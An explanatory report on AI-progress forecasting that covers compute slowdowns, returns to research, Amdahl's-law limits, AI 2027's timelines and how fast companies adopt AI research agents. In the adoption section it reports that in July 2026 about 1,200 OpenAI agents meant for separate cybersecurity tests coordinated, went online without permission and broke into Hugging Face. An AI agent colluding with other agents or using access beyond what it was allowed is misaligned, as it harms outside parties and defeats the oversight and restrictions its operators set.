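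They do not regard the evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and other theories would also predict a constant slope. The test is also limited to γ, the direct effect of training compute, and holds algorithms fixed. With λ/β at 0.95, nearly half of the predicted slowdown comes from algorithms improving more slowly, which the test doesn't examine. If algorithmic progress did not depend on computing power at all, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

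### From a slowdown to a date

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate, and that OpenAI's compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 pace. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They forecast that this slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The delay would be seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability and two years for one-week tasks at 50%.

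The earlier illustration, in which a horizon of 8 hours doubles every 7 months and reaches 160 hours in 30 months, shows why the delays differ so much. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes 14 months and the wait becomes 60 months. If compute growth halves after two years, the horizon has already doubled 3.4 times out of the 4.3 needed. The remaining 0.9 doublings take 12.5 months instead of 6, so the milestone arrives after about 37 months.

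In general, suppose a milestone would arrive after T months on trend, and growth falls to a fraction *s* of its old rate after τ months. If T is later than τ, the milestone arrives after

τ + (T − τ) / s

months. When growth halves, the delay is T − τ. Every month by which the milestone lay beyond the start of the slowdown adds another month.

This also explains why higher reliability means a longer delay. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. Growing from 1.6 to 160 hours takes over 46 months at the trend rate. If growth halves after two years, the delay is more than 22 months, compared with 6 months at 50% reliability.

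The slowdown in OpenAI's projection must more than halve the growth rate. Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about two doublings, or 14 months on trend, but the delay grows from two years to four over that stretch. That implies growth at somewhat more than a third of its old rate, though this estimate is rough because the published delays are in whole years.

Whitfill and colleagues used a trend line on which AI would reach one-week tasks in late 2027 at the earliest, but recent systems already do such tasks. The table therefore starts from a 40-hour horizon in December 2026 and applies the rule to a case where compute growth halves in January 2029, using both the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the older one of 7 months.

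| Horizon needed | On trend, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay | On trend, doubling every 7 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | July 2027 | none | February 2028 | none |
| 1 working year | August 2028 | none | March 2030 | 15 months |
| 10 working years | August 2029 | 7 months | February 2032 | 38 months |

If the horizon keeps doubling at the recent pace, a slowdown that begins in 2029 delays the milestone only if the milestone requires a horizon of several years. With the older doubling time, the same slowdown has a large effect on the forecast. A forecaster should therefore settle the doubling time and the required horizon before arguing about compute, because they determine whether the slowdown begins before the milestone is reached.

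The delays are longer if horizon growth flattens as compute rises. Whitfill and colleagues found that one-week tasks would arrive seven years late with the downward-bending curve, instead of two. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if the returns to compute are diminishing. But the downward-bending curve was fitted to models far smaller than those of 2026, and the horizon has since risen faster than even a straight line would predict.

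### Researchers, AI agents and the division of compute

The rule's most contestable assumption is that experiment compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more computing power. They expect the rule to fail if one begins.

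They relax the assumption in an appendix by replacing experiment compute in the second equation with a mixture of compute and labour, giving labour a weight of about two thirds based on an estimate for OpenAI. Halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. In the example above, an immediate halving would mean a wait of 55 months instead of 60. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because labour has no effect on the part of the gain that comes directly from larger training runs. If hiring slows along with compute, as it might when both depend on the same investors, the original rule applies again.

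AI agents could make the labour term grow much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow horizon growth somewhat. It also predicts that AI will take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for one-month tasks. Horizons have now reached that range, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

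That 1.9-fold acceleration is hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule. It did not come from training compute, so under the rule it would all have to come from faster growth in experiment compute. If Anthropic's experiment compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have had to start growing about 23-fold a year. Even at the bottom of METR's interval, a 1.5-fold acceleration, it would have had to grow about ninefold a year. It is much more likely that labour now matters, at least at Anthropic, and that a slowdown in compute would delay a milestone by less than the rule implies. How much less depends on how far AI labour can replace experiment compute.

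Constant proportions are another simplification, since a company can shift compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* raises this option. If a company increases training's share of its research compute from 10% to 20%, training compute doubles, experiment compute falls by a ninth, and the formula gives a horizon about 30% longer. At a 7-month doubling time, that brings a milestone forward by less than three months, and the company can't repeat the shift many times.

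### The simpler rule in *AI 2027*

In their benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed as a rule of thumb that compute growth would halve from 2029, because companies would find it hard to keep raising their investment unless a superhuman coder (SC) had already arrived. They also expected the research workforce to grow more slowly from about 2028, and modelled this by halving human-driven progress.

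This differs from the proportionality rule in what slows algorithmic progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and compute for the other half, and their April 2025 model did not tie algorithmic progress to experiment compute. Halving compute growth would therefore remove only a quarter of total progress. The slower workforce growth brings the reduction to about half, before any contribution from AI.

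In May 2025, Lifland replaced these assumptions with more detailed schedules for compute and labour. The compute schedule moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median by two months and the labour schedule moved it by four, but neither changed the time-horizon-extension median. This fits the formula above, because a slowdown would have had little time to act by the time-horizon median, which was February 2029 after all the revisions. The benchmarks-and-gaps median was March 2030.

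The same kind of revision had a larger effect later that year. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), slower projected growth in compute and staff delayed the SC date by about a year. With median settings, the new model gave an SC date of December 2031, so more of the progress towards an SC had to happen during the years of slow growth.

### The window before 2030

Some forecasters go further and conclude from the expected slowdown that AI will probably either reach the milestone by about 2030 or take much longer. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argues this in *The case for AGI by 2030*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means roughly an AI that matches humans at most knowledge work, though Todd is most interested in AI that can contribute to AI research.

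Todd argued that AI companies are most likely to find more powerful systems while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest, and expected both to slow between about 2028 and 2032. By then, training runs would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and the next tenfold increase would require trillions. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and a company can repeat such an increase only a few times before it runs out of qualified people. If AI has not begun to contribute to research by the time growth slows, the chance that it will do so in any given year falls substantially. Todd gave roughly even odds to success by about 2030 and to a slowdown, though the estimate varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day".

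Todd calculates that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5 if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of threefold. That looks too long, because if each grows by 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leap takes just under 7 years. It would take close to 14 years only if effective compute as a whole grew by 50% a year.

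Other estimates suggest that growth will slow by about half. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take two decades instead of one, until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by around 2029. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a reason for slower growth that doesn't depend on investors: by 2030, AI companies will have little chip production left to take from other industries. Wiblin estimates that the number of machines that print chips grows by 20% a year. If each chip also improves by 35% a year, the long-run rate that Todd cites, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year compared with threefold now, which is a little under half the present rate on a logarithmic scale.

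Slower progress lowers the yearly chance of reaching a milestone. If that chance is 20% at full speed and progress halves, each year brings half a year's worth of progress, and the chance falls to about 11%. This is a substantial fall, but the chance of reaching the milestone over a longer period is still considerable, because ten years at half speed bring as much progress as five years at full speed.

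The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, and forecasters have previously expected it too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review which found that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had both underestimated the growth of effective compute. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Todd's financial limit has also moved. In March 2025, spending hundreds of billions of dollars looked two steps away, but Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026. Wiblin still expects a slowdown after 2030 if nothing new turns up, but considers fully automated AI research plausible in 2028.

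Slower growth in computing power mostly affects the late tail of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2033, then decides that the rate of progress will halve from January 2029. The median stays the same, but the 90% point moves to the end of 2038. The May 2025 version of the time-horizon-extension method also had a long late tail, and slower compute growth was one of several reasons. Its most likely year for an SC was 2027, its median was early 2029 and its 90th percentile was 2052.

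However, a falling yearly chance is not in itself evidence of a slowdown. In August 2026, one version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. If no AC has arrived yet, the chance of one arriving in a given year is therefore about 30% before 2030 and about 20% afterwards. Lifland and colleagues report that Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. With his figures, the yearly chance falls from about 24% to 13%.

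Part of that fall would occur even if compute kept growing just as fast. If no AC exists by 2030, building one is probably harder than forecasters thought, and that alone is a reason to expect a longer wait. Lasting disagreement among experts is another reason for a long tail, and Toby Ord recommends a broad distribution because of it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The AI Futures Model also already includes slower growth in compute and staff. Its developers had not updated those projections since December 2025, and Halstead now considers them too low for investment. A forecaster who lowers such a model's probabilities for later years because fast compute growth will have ended is counting the same slowdown twice.

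## Limits inside AI research that more AI workers do not remove

A company that automates research will have far more AI workers than it ever had human ones, even if its computing power grows slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million human researchers, if an AI as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's systems. The estimate is based on the chips generating about 10 trillion tokens a day and AI agents using about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be a huge increase in labour. Research would not speed up by the same factor, because it also needs experiments, data and time.

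### One fast part in a slow whole

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest runs as before, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI agents do 90% of research work 30 times faster. The total then runs 7.7 times faster, and the remaining tenth takes up 77% of the time. Even with infinitely fast agents, the total could never run more than 10 times faster.

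Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed. In practice, a company can partly make up for scarce computing power with more thought, for example by designing each experiment more carefully. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. If *K* is the computing power for research and *L* is research labour, output is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

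Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for fixed compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits output however much labour the company adds. The table uses equal weights and fixed compute.

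| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 30 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | no limit |
| 2 | 10.5 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the function is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work accelerated. A superhuman coder (SC) would give a company 30 times as many coders, each 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. If all research labour grew that much, output at this elasticity would only double.

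Chan and colleagues suggest that large speed-ups are plausible because progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. But at an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while increasing it tenfold makes research only 1.8 times faster. People can therefore agree that losing researchers would slow research badly and still disagree about how much adding them would help.

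### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices AI companies have made. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so the companies' response to that change should reveal how easily compute replaces labour. They fitted the equation

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

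where *w* is the average wage and *c* the price of a unit of computing power. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from cloud rental rates.

This first specification gave an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. With equal weights, 30 times the labour would raise output about twelvefold.

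The second specification uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. An improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it near the scale of the company's best systems. This specification gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, experiments and labour would be perfect complements, and thirty times the labour would add nothing without more experiments.

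Wages became a smaller share of research spending, which can imply either that compute substitutes well for researchers or that it does not, depending on how compute is measured. If it is measured as raw compute, labour became relatively expensive and companies moved their spending away from it, as they would if compute were a good substitute. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, frontier training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

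Neither specification is convincing. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should hardly have changed the elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The second specification has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimated elasticity depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices.

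Their checks on different years, and on DeepMind alone, showed the same contrast. But calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, below 1, so even the optimistic specification does not firmly establish that labour can replace compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

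The underlying question is how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI might learn to do it better. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some improvements help only in large models. More efficient algorithms do not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion. A company gets more near-frontier experiments only if it extrapolates better from small ones or if its research compute grows faster than the compute it uses for training runs.

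### Returns to research effort

More labour meets diminishing returns even when compute is plentiful. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and large teams duplicate each other's work. The standard equation for this has the same form as the one behind the proportionality rule for compute slowdowns, except that *E* now stands for research labour, human and AI together:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

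*A* is software quality. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

This ratio matters for forecasts well before AI does all the research. If AI permanently doubles research effort, progress speeds up at first but gradually returns to its old pace, because improvements become harder to find. The software ends up *r* doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been. With *r* = 1.4 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the total gain is about six months. The *AI 2027* timelines model implicitly assumed that a permanent doubling of effort would permanently double the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project found this mistake and corrected it in its December 2025 model.

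Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues base the size of *r* on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging over the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today within about 17 months.

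That calculation is fragile. The 90% interval lies wholly above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, but duplicated work should push λ below 1. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

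The estimates may also be biased. They come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments and training runs, which would make the true *r* lower. But they leave out most improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make it higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

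Whether the estimates of *r* imply acceleration depends on how easily labour can replace compute in experiments, which is unresolved. According to Whitfill and Wu, *r* must exceed 1 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two have equal weights, labour counts for only half as much, so *r* must exceed 2, which is higher than any of the three central estimates. If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

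### Data, human-only tasks and training time

Data may run short too. According to research cited by Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Companies can already partly avoid these limits in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. Much AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result. In biology, by contrast, feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

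Lack of data is thus more likely to delay an AI that can judge which research is worth doing than one that can write code. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of data matters. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, while another group finds that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data (both cited by Cunningham and colleagues). If Millidge is right, part of past algorithmic progress came from steps that companies can take only once, such as filtering low-quality text out of the training set. However, AI systems could help build the practice environments that supply much of the newer training data.

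Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Amdahl's law suggests that if people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can never run more than ten times faster. But people whose other work has been automated can move to the tasks that remain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the ceiling when AI does a share α of research tasks and the supply of AI labour is unlimited:

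maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5 with 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 100. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of ten, and moving the whole human staff to the remaining tenth of the tasks adds another factor of ten. This ceiling is too high where tasks don't divide well, since ten people can't make one decision ten times faster than one person. Still, a few unautomated tasks limit research less than a simple use of Amdahl's law implies, and the ceiling rises steeply as their number falls.

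A large training run can take three months or more, and extra workers don't make it finish sooner. If a new model needs nine months of research and three months of training, and AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, about a threefold speed-up. The 17-month calculation above has the same problem, because its third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less than a long training run. By the time progress is ten times faster, a doubling takes two weeks. Gains that fast can feed back into research only if they reach the AI workforce without a full training run.

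Companies can make some progress without waiting for a new training run, by improving a model they have already trained or by reducing the computing power it needs so that the same chips can run more copies. More efficient training also shortens the run needed to reach a given level of ability. Nobody knows how much progress these methods allow, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow research.

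### How strong the feedback is now

Earlier work was mostly about what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Two economics papers from autumn 2026 instead use data on partly automated research to examine whether progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For AI progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore make research roughly twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

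Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is 9% per point compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would require more than a ninefold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

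This is compatible with METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing at the time, and AI can make research considerably faster long before the process could continue without them. The acceleration could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI speeds up only the parts of model development where results are easy to check, such as making code run efficiently. If the chips already run at 50% efficiency, that part can improve at most twofold, and overall progress then slows until AI begins to help with the rest. Extending a few months of fast progress over several years assumes that no such limit is near.

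Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Most models combine the two. Progress sustains itself only if the returns on both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

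Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability by combining METR's time-horizon trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's suite. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. Removing the part of the trend due to growing compute gives returns on capability of 3.45. The returns on efficiency are only 1.07, because the efficiency of AI systems has grown barely faster than the number of research staff. The 95% intervals, 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, both include values below 1.

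In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the input ranges only reflect values from published studies. The comparison between the two returns is more robust, with efficiency the weaker one in 80% of cases. This makes the cost of running AI researchers a more likely limit than the tasks they cannot yet do. Data on how fast this cost is falling would therefore be especially useful to forecasters, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

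Neither paper settles whether the need for experiments will slow research. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its results describe what AI labour could do if companies could run all the experiments they needed.

### The Amdahl objection to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* estimated that people working without AI help or additional compute would need more than a century to get from the systems of 2025 to superintelligence. It forecast that AI would shorten this to a few years. Research would go 5 times faster with a superhuman coder (SC), 25 times faster with an AI that surpasses the best human researchers, and eventually 2,000 times faster.

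In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work, including collecting data, designing evaluations and supervising training runs. In the comments, the critic gave an example in which AI hardly helps with 10 of 200 activities. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster.

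The forecasters had already answered part of this objection. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up the other work to a factor of two. But an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double progress, because researchers would learn more from each one. The critic replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but real research has many parts that can't all compensate for one another. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

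Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more effective answer, pointing out that the weakest relevant skill determines when AI reaches each milestone. An AI counts as a superhuman researcher only when it beats people at every part of the job, including whichever part would otherwise hold up the rest. One of the forecasters agreed and said their analysis already accounted for such bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

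However, this answer makes the milestone harder to reach, because AI must first master every part of the job, and the critic accordingly considered later dates for it. The objection also still partly applies at the SC stage, because an SC only has to do the engineering. If it sped up nothing else, and the pace of research depended only on how long the work took, engineering would have to make up more than 80% of the work for research to go five times faster.

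At the end of the discussion, one commenter argued that hard-to-automate tasks were the wrong thing to worry about, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could matter a great deal. The commenter still thought better research taste, meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, could make the same compute over 100 times more useful. They reasoned that the best employees of AI companies are perhaps 10 times better than the median at using compute, so an AI two such tenfold gaps above the best would be 100 times better than those employees. This argument extends a rough guess about people far beyond the human range, and the critic was not persuaded that such gains were possible.

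### Adding experiment compute to the forecast

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 time-horizon-extension method, labour was the only input to software progress, so more AI coders always meant faster progress. The project's December 2025 model added experiment compute as a second input. With Lifland's median settings and each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last, the forecast date for a superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the added input was one of several reasons for the change.

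| Change to the model | Approximate effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Less speed-up from AI before the SC arrives | 2 years later |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year later |

The two-year item also belongs partly to the limits on research, because it includes the correction for diminishing returns. The rest comes from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before the SC stage, and about half of that reduction was due to a bug in the old code. In total, limits inside the research process delayed the SC by between one and three years. The new model does not treat data separately, but assumes that data improve in step with algorithms.

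These corrections may have been too strong, since the model later underestimated AI's part in Anthropic's acceleration. Either experiment compute and diminishing returns limit research less than they do in the model, or AI contributed more labour than the model's developers expected. Figures from one company are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

After coding is automated, progress in the model depends increasingly on research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of the AI speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings became faster. The model leaves out the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute. Lifland expected this to shorten the time from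 automated coding to superintelligence, but it would do little to bring forward the date when coding is automated.

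## From a capable system to automated research: adoption, review and trust

Data, computing power and diminishing returns would limit research even if companies handed work to AI as soon as AI could do it. In practice there is a further delay, because after an AI system passes a test, someone at the company still has to describe the real task, give the system access to the right machines, check and fix the result, and take responsibility for it. The company needs a person for the task until AI also does these things or they become unnecessary.

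### From a passed test to a finished job

A test comes with a written task and a scoring rule, but in research somebody has to produce both, often from a vague idea, and AI systems still misread what people want. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest model as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user asked for. A misread instruction wastes all the time the agent spends on the wrong task, plus the time the researcher takes to notice. People also still choose the larger goals. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, a September 2026 report on how the company's researchers use AI agents, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

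Access is the next source of delay. METR's tests run in a closed environment, but an agent doing real research needs access to the company's code and computing clusters, and permission to make changes there. Granting this is risky. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to take cybersecurity tests separately began to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions, and research teams had to rebuild their workflows. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power that teams gave to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they moved about 85% of the lost amount to other models. The restrictions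 therefore slowed work on the best model much more than they reduced the total amount of work.

Review and correction determine how much of a researcher's time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, describing it takes *s* hours, checking the agent's result takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, then

uplift = h / (s + c + (1 − p) × h)

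If a four-hour task needs one hour of describing and checking when it is given to an agent, a success rate of 25% brings no gain, 46% brings an uplift of 1.27x, and 79% brings 2.2x. Even a perfect agent gives only 4x, because that hour remains. OpenAI measured these three success rates in October on different sets of research tasks.

The formula undervalues failed attempts, which are often useful and can be rescued with a hint. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July had needed at least one intervention. The formula is also too optimistic in assuming that the person notices every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

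Accountability is different from review, although the same person often handles both. Someone has to approve a code change or the start of an expensive training run, and explain it if it goes wrong. As AI improves, its work needs less correction, but the approval requirement stays until the company decides to drop it. While it remains, the number of people available to give approvals limits how many are given. An engineer who can properly check eight changes a day can approve only eight, even if agents write a thousand.

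Finally, people have to change how they work. A researcher who gives one agent one task and waits for the answer gains little. By October, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more agents at once at peak times. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These changes took months, which is quick for a large organisation.

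Misread instructions and frequent mistakes delay the Automated Coder (AC) itself, because a company would not give up its engineers for an AI whose work they constantly had to correct. Access rules and approval requirements delay only the faster research that should follow, since a company could prefer the AI to all its engineers and still make it wait for approval.

### Measurements of individual workers

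METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, or uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include a 0% change.

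METR thinks these figures are probably too low because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made both problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

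The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and nobody knows how much they would have changed the result. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using values chosen to favour a large effect, and finds a speed-up of about 20%. This makes it seem unlikely that the experiment missed a twofold speed-up for these developers in late 2025, but doesn't rule it out, because the values for tasks that nobody submitted are still guesses.

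Surveys can cover the people and tasks that such an experiment misses, but they measure beliefs. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed, and 1.4x to 2x for value depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

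Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is also far from random. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains, which rose from 1.25x to about 4x in the seven months to spring 2026. Measured as uplift minus one, the gain rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Exaggeration alone could produce this growth only if it was getting worse, because employees who always reported twice their true gain would still give the right doubling time. A change in who answered could also produce it. According to METR, Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20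 respondents each, while its April survey for Mythos Preview polled 130 people.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses code output rather than opinions to estimate AI's uplift to research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. If research output is an equally weighted product of code and other work, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

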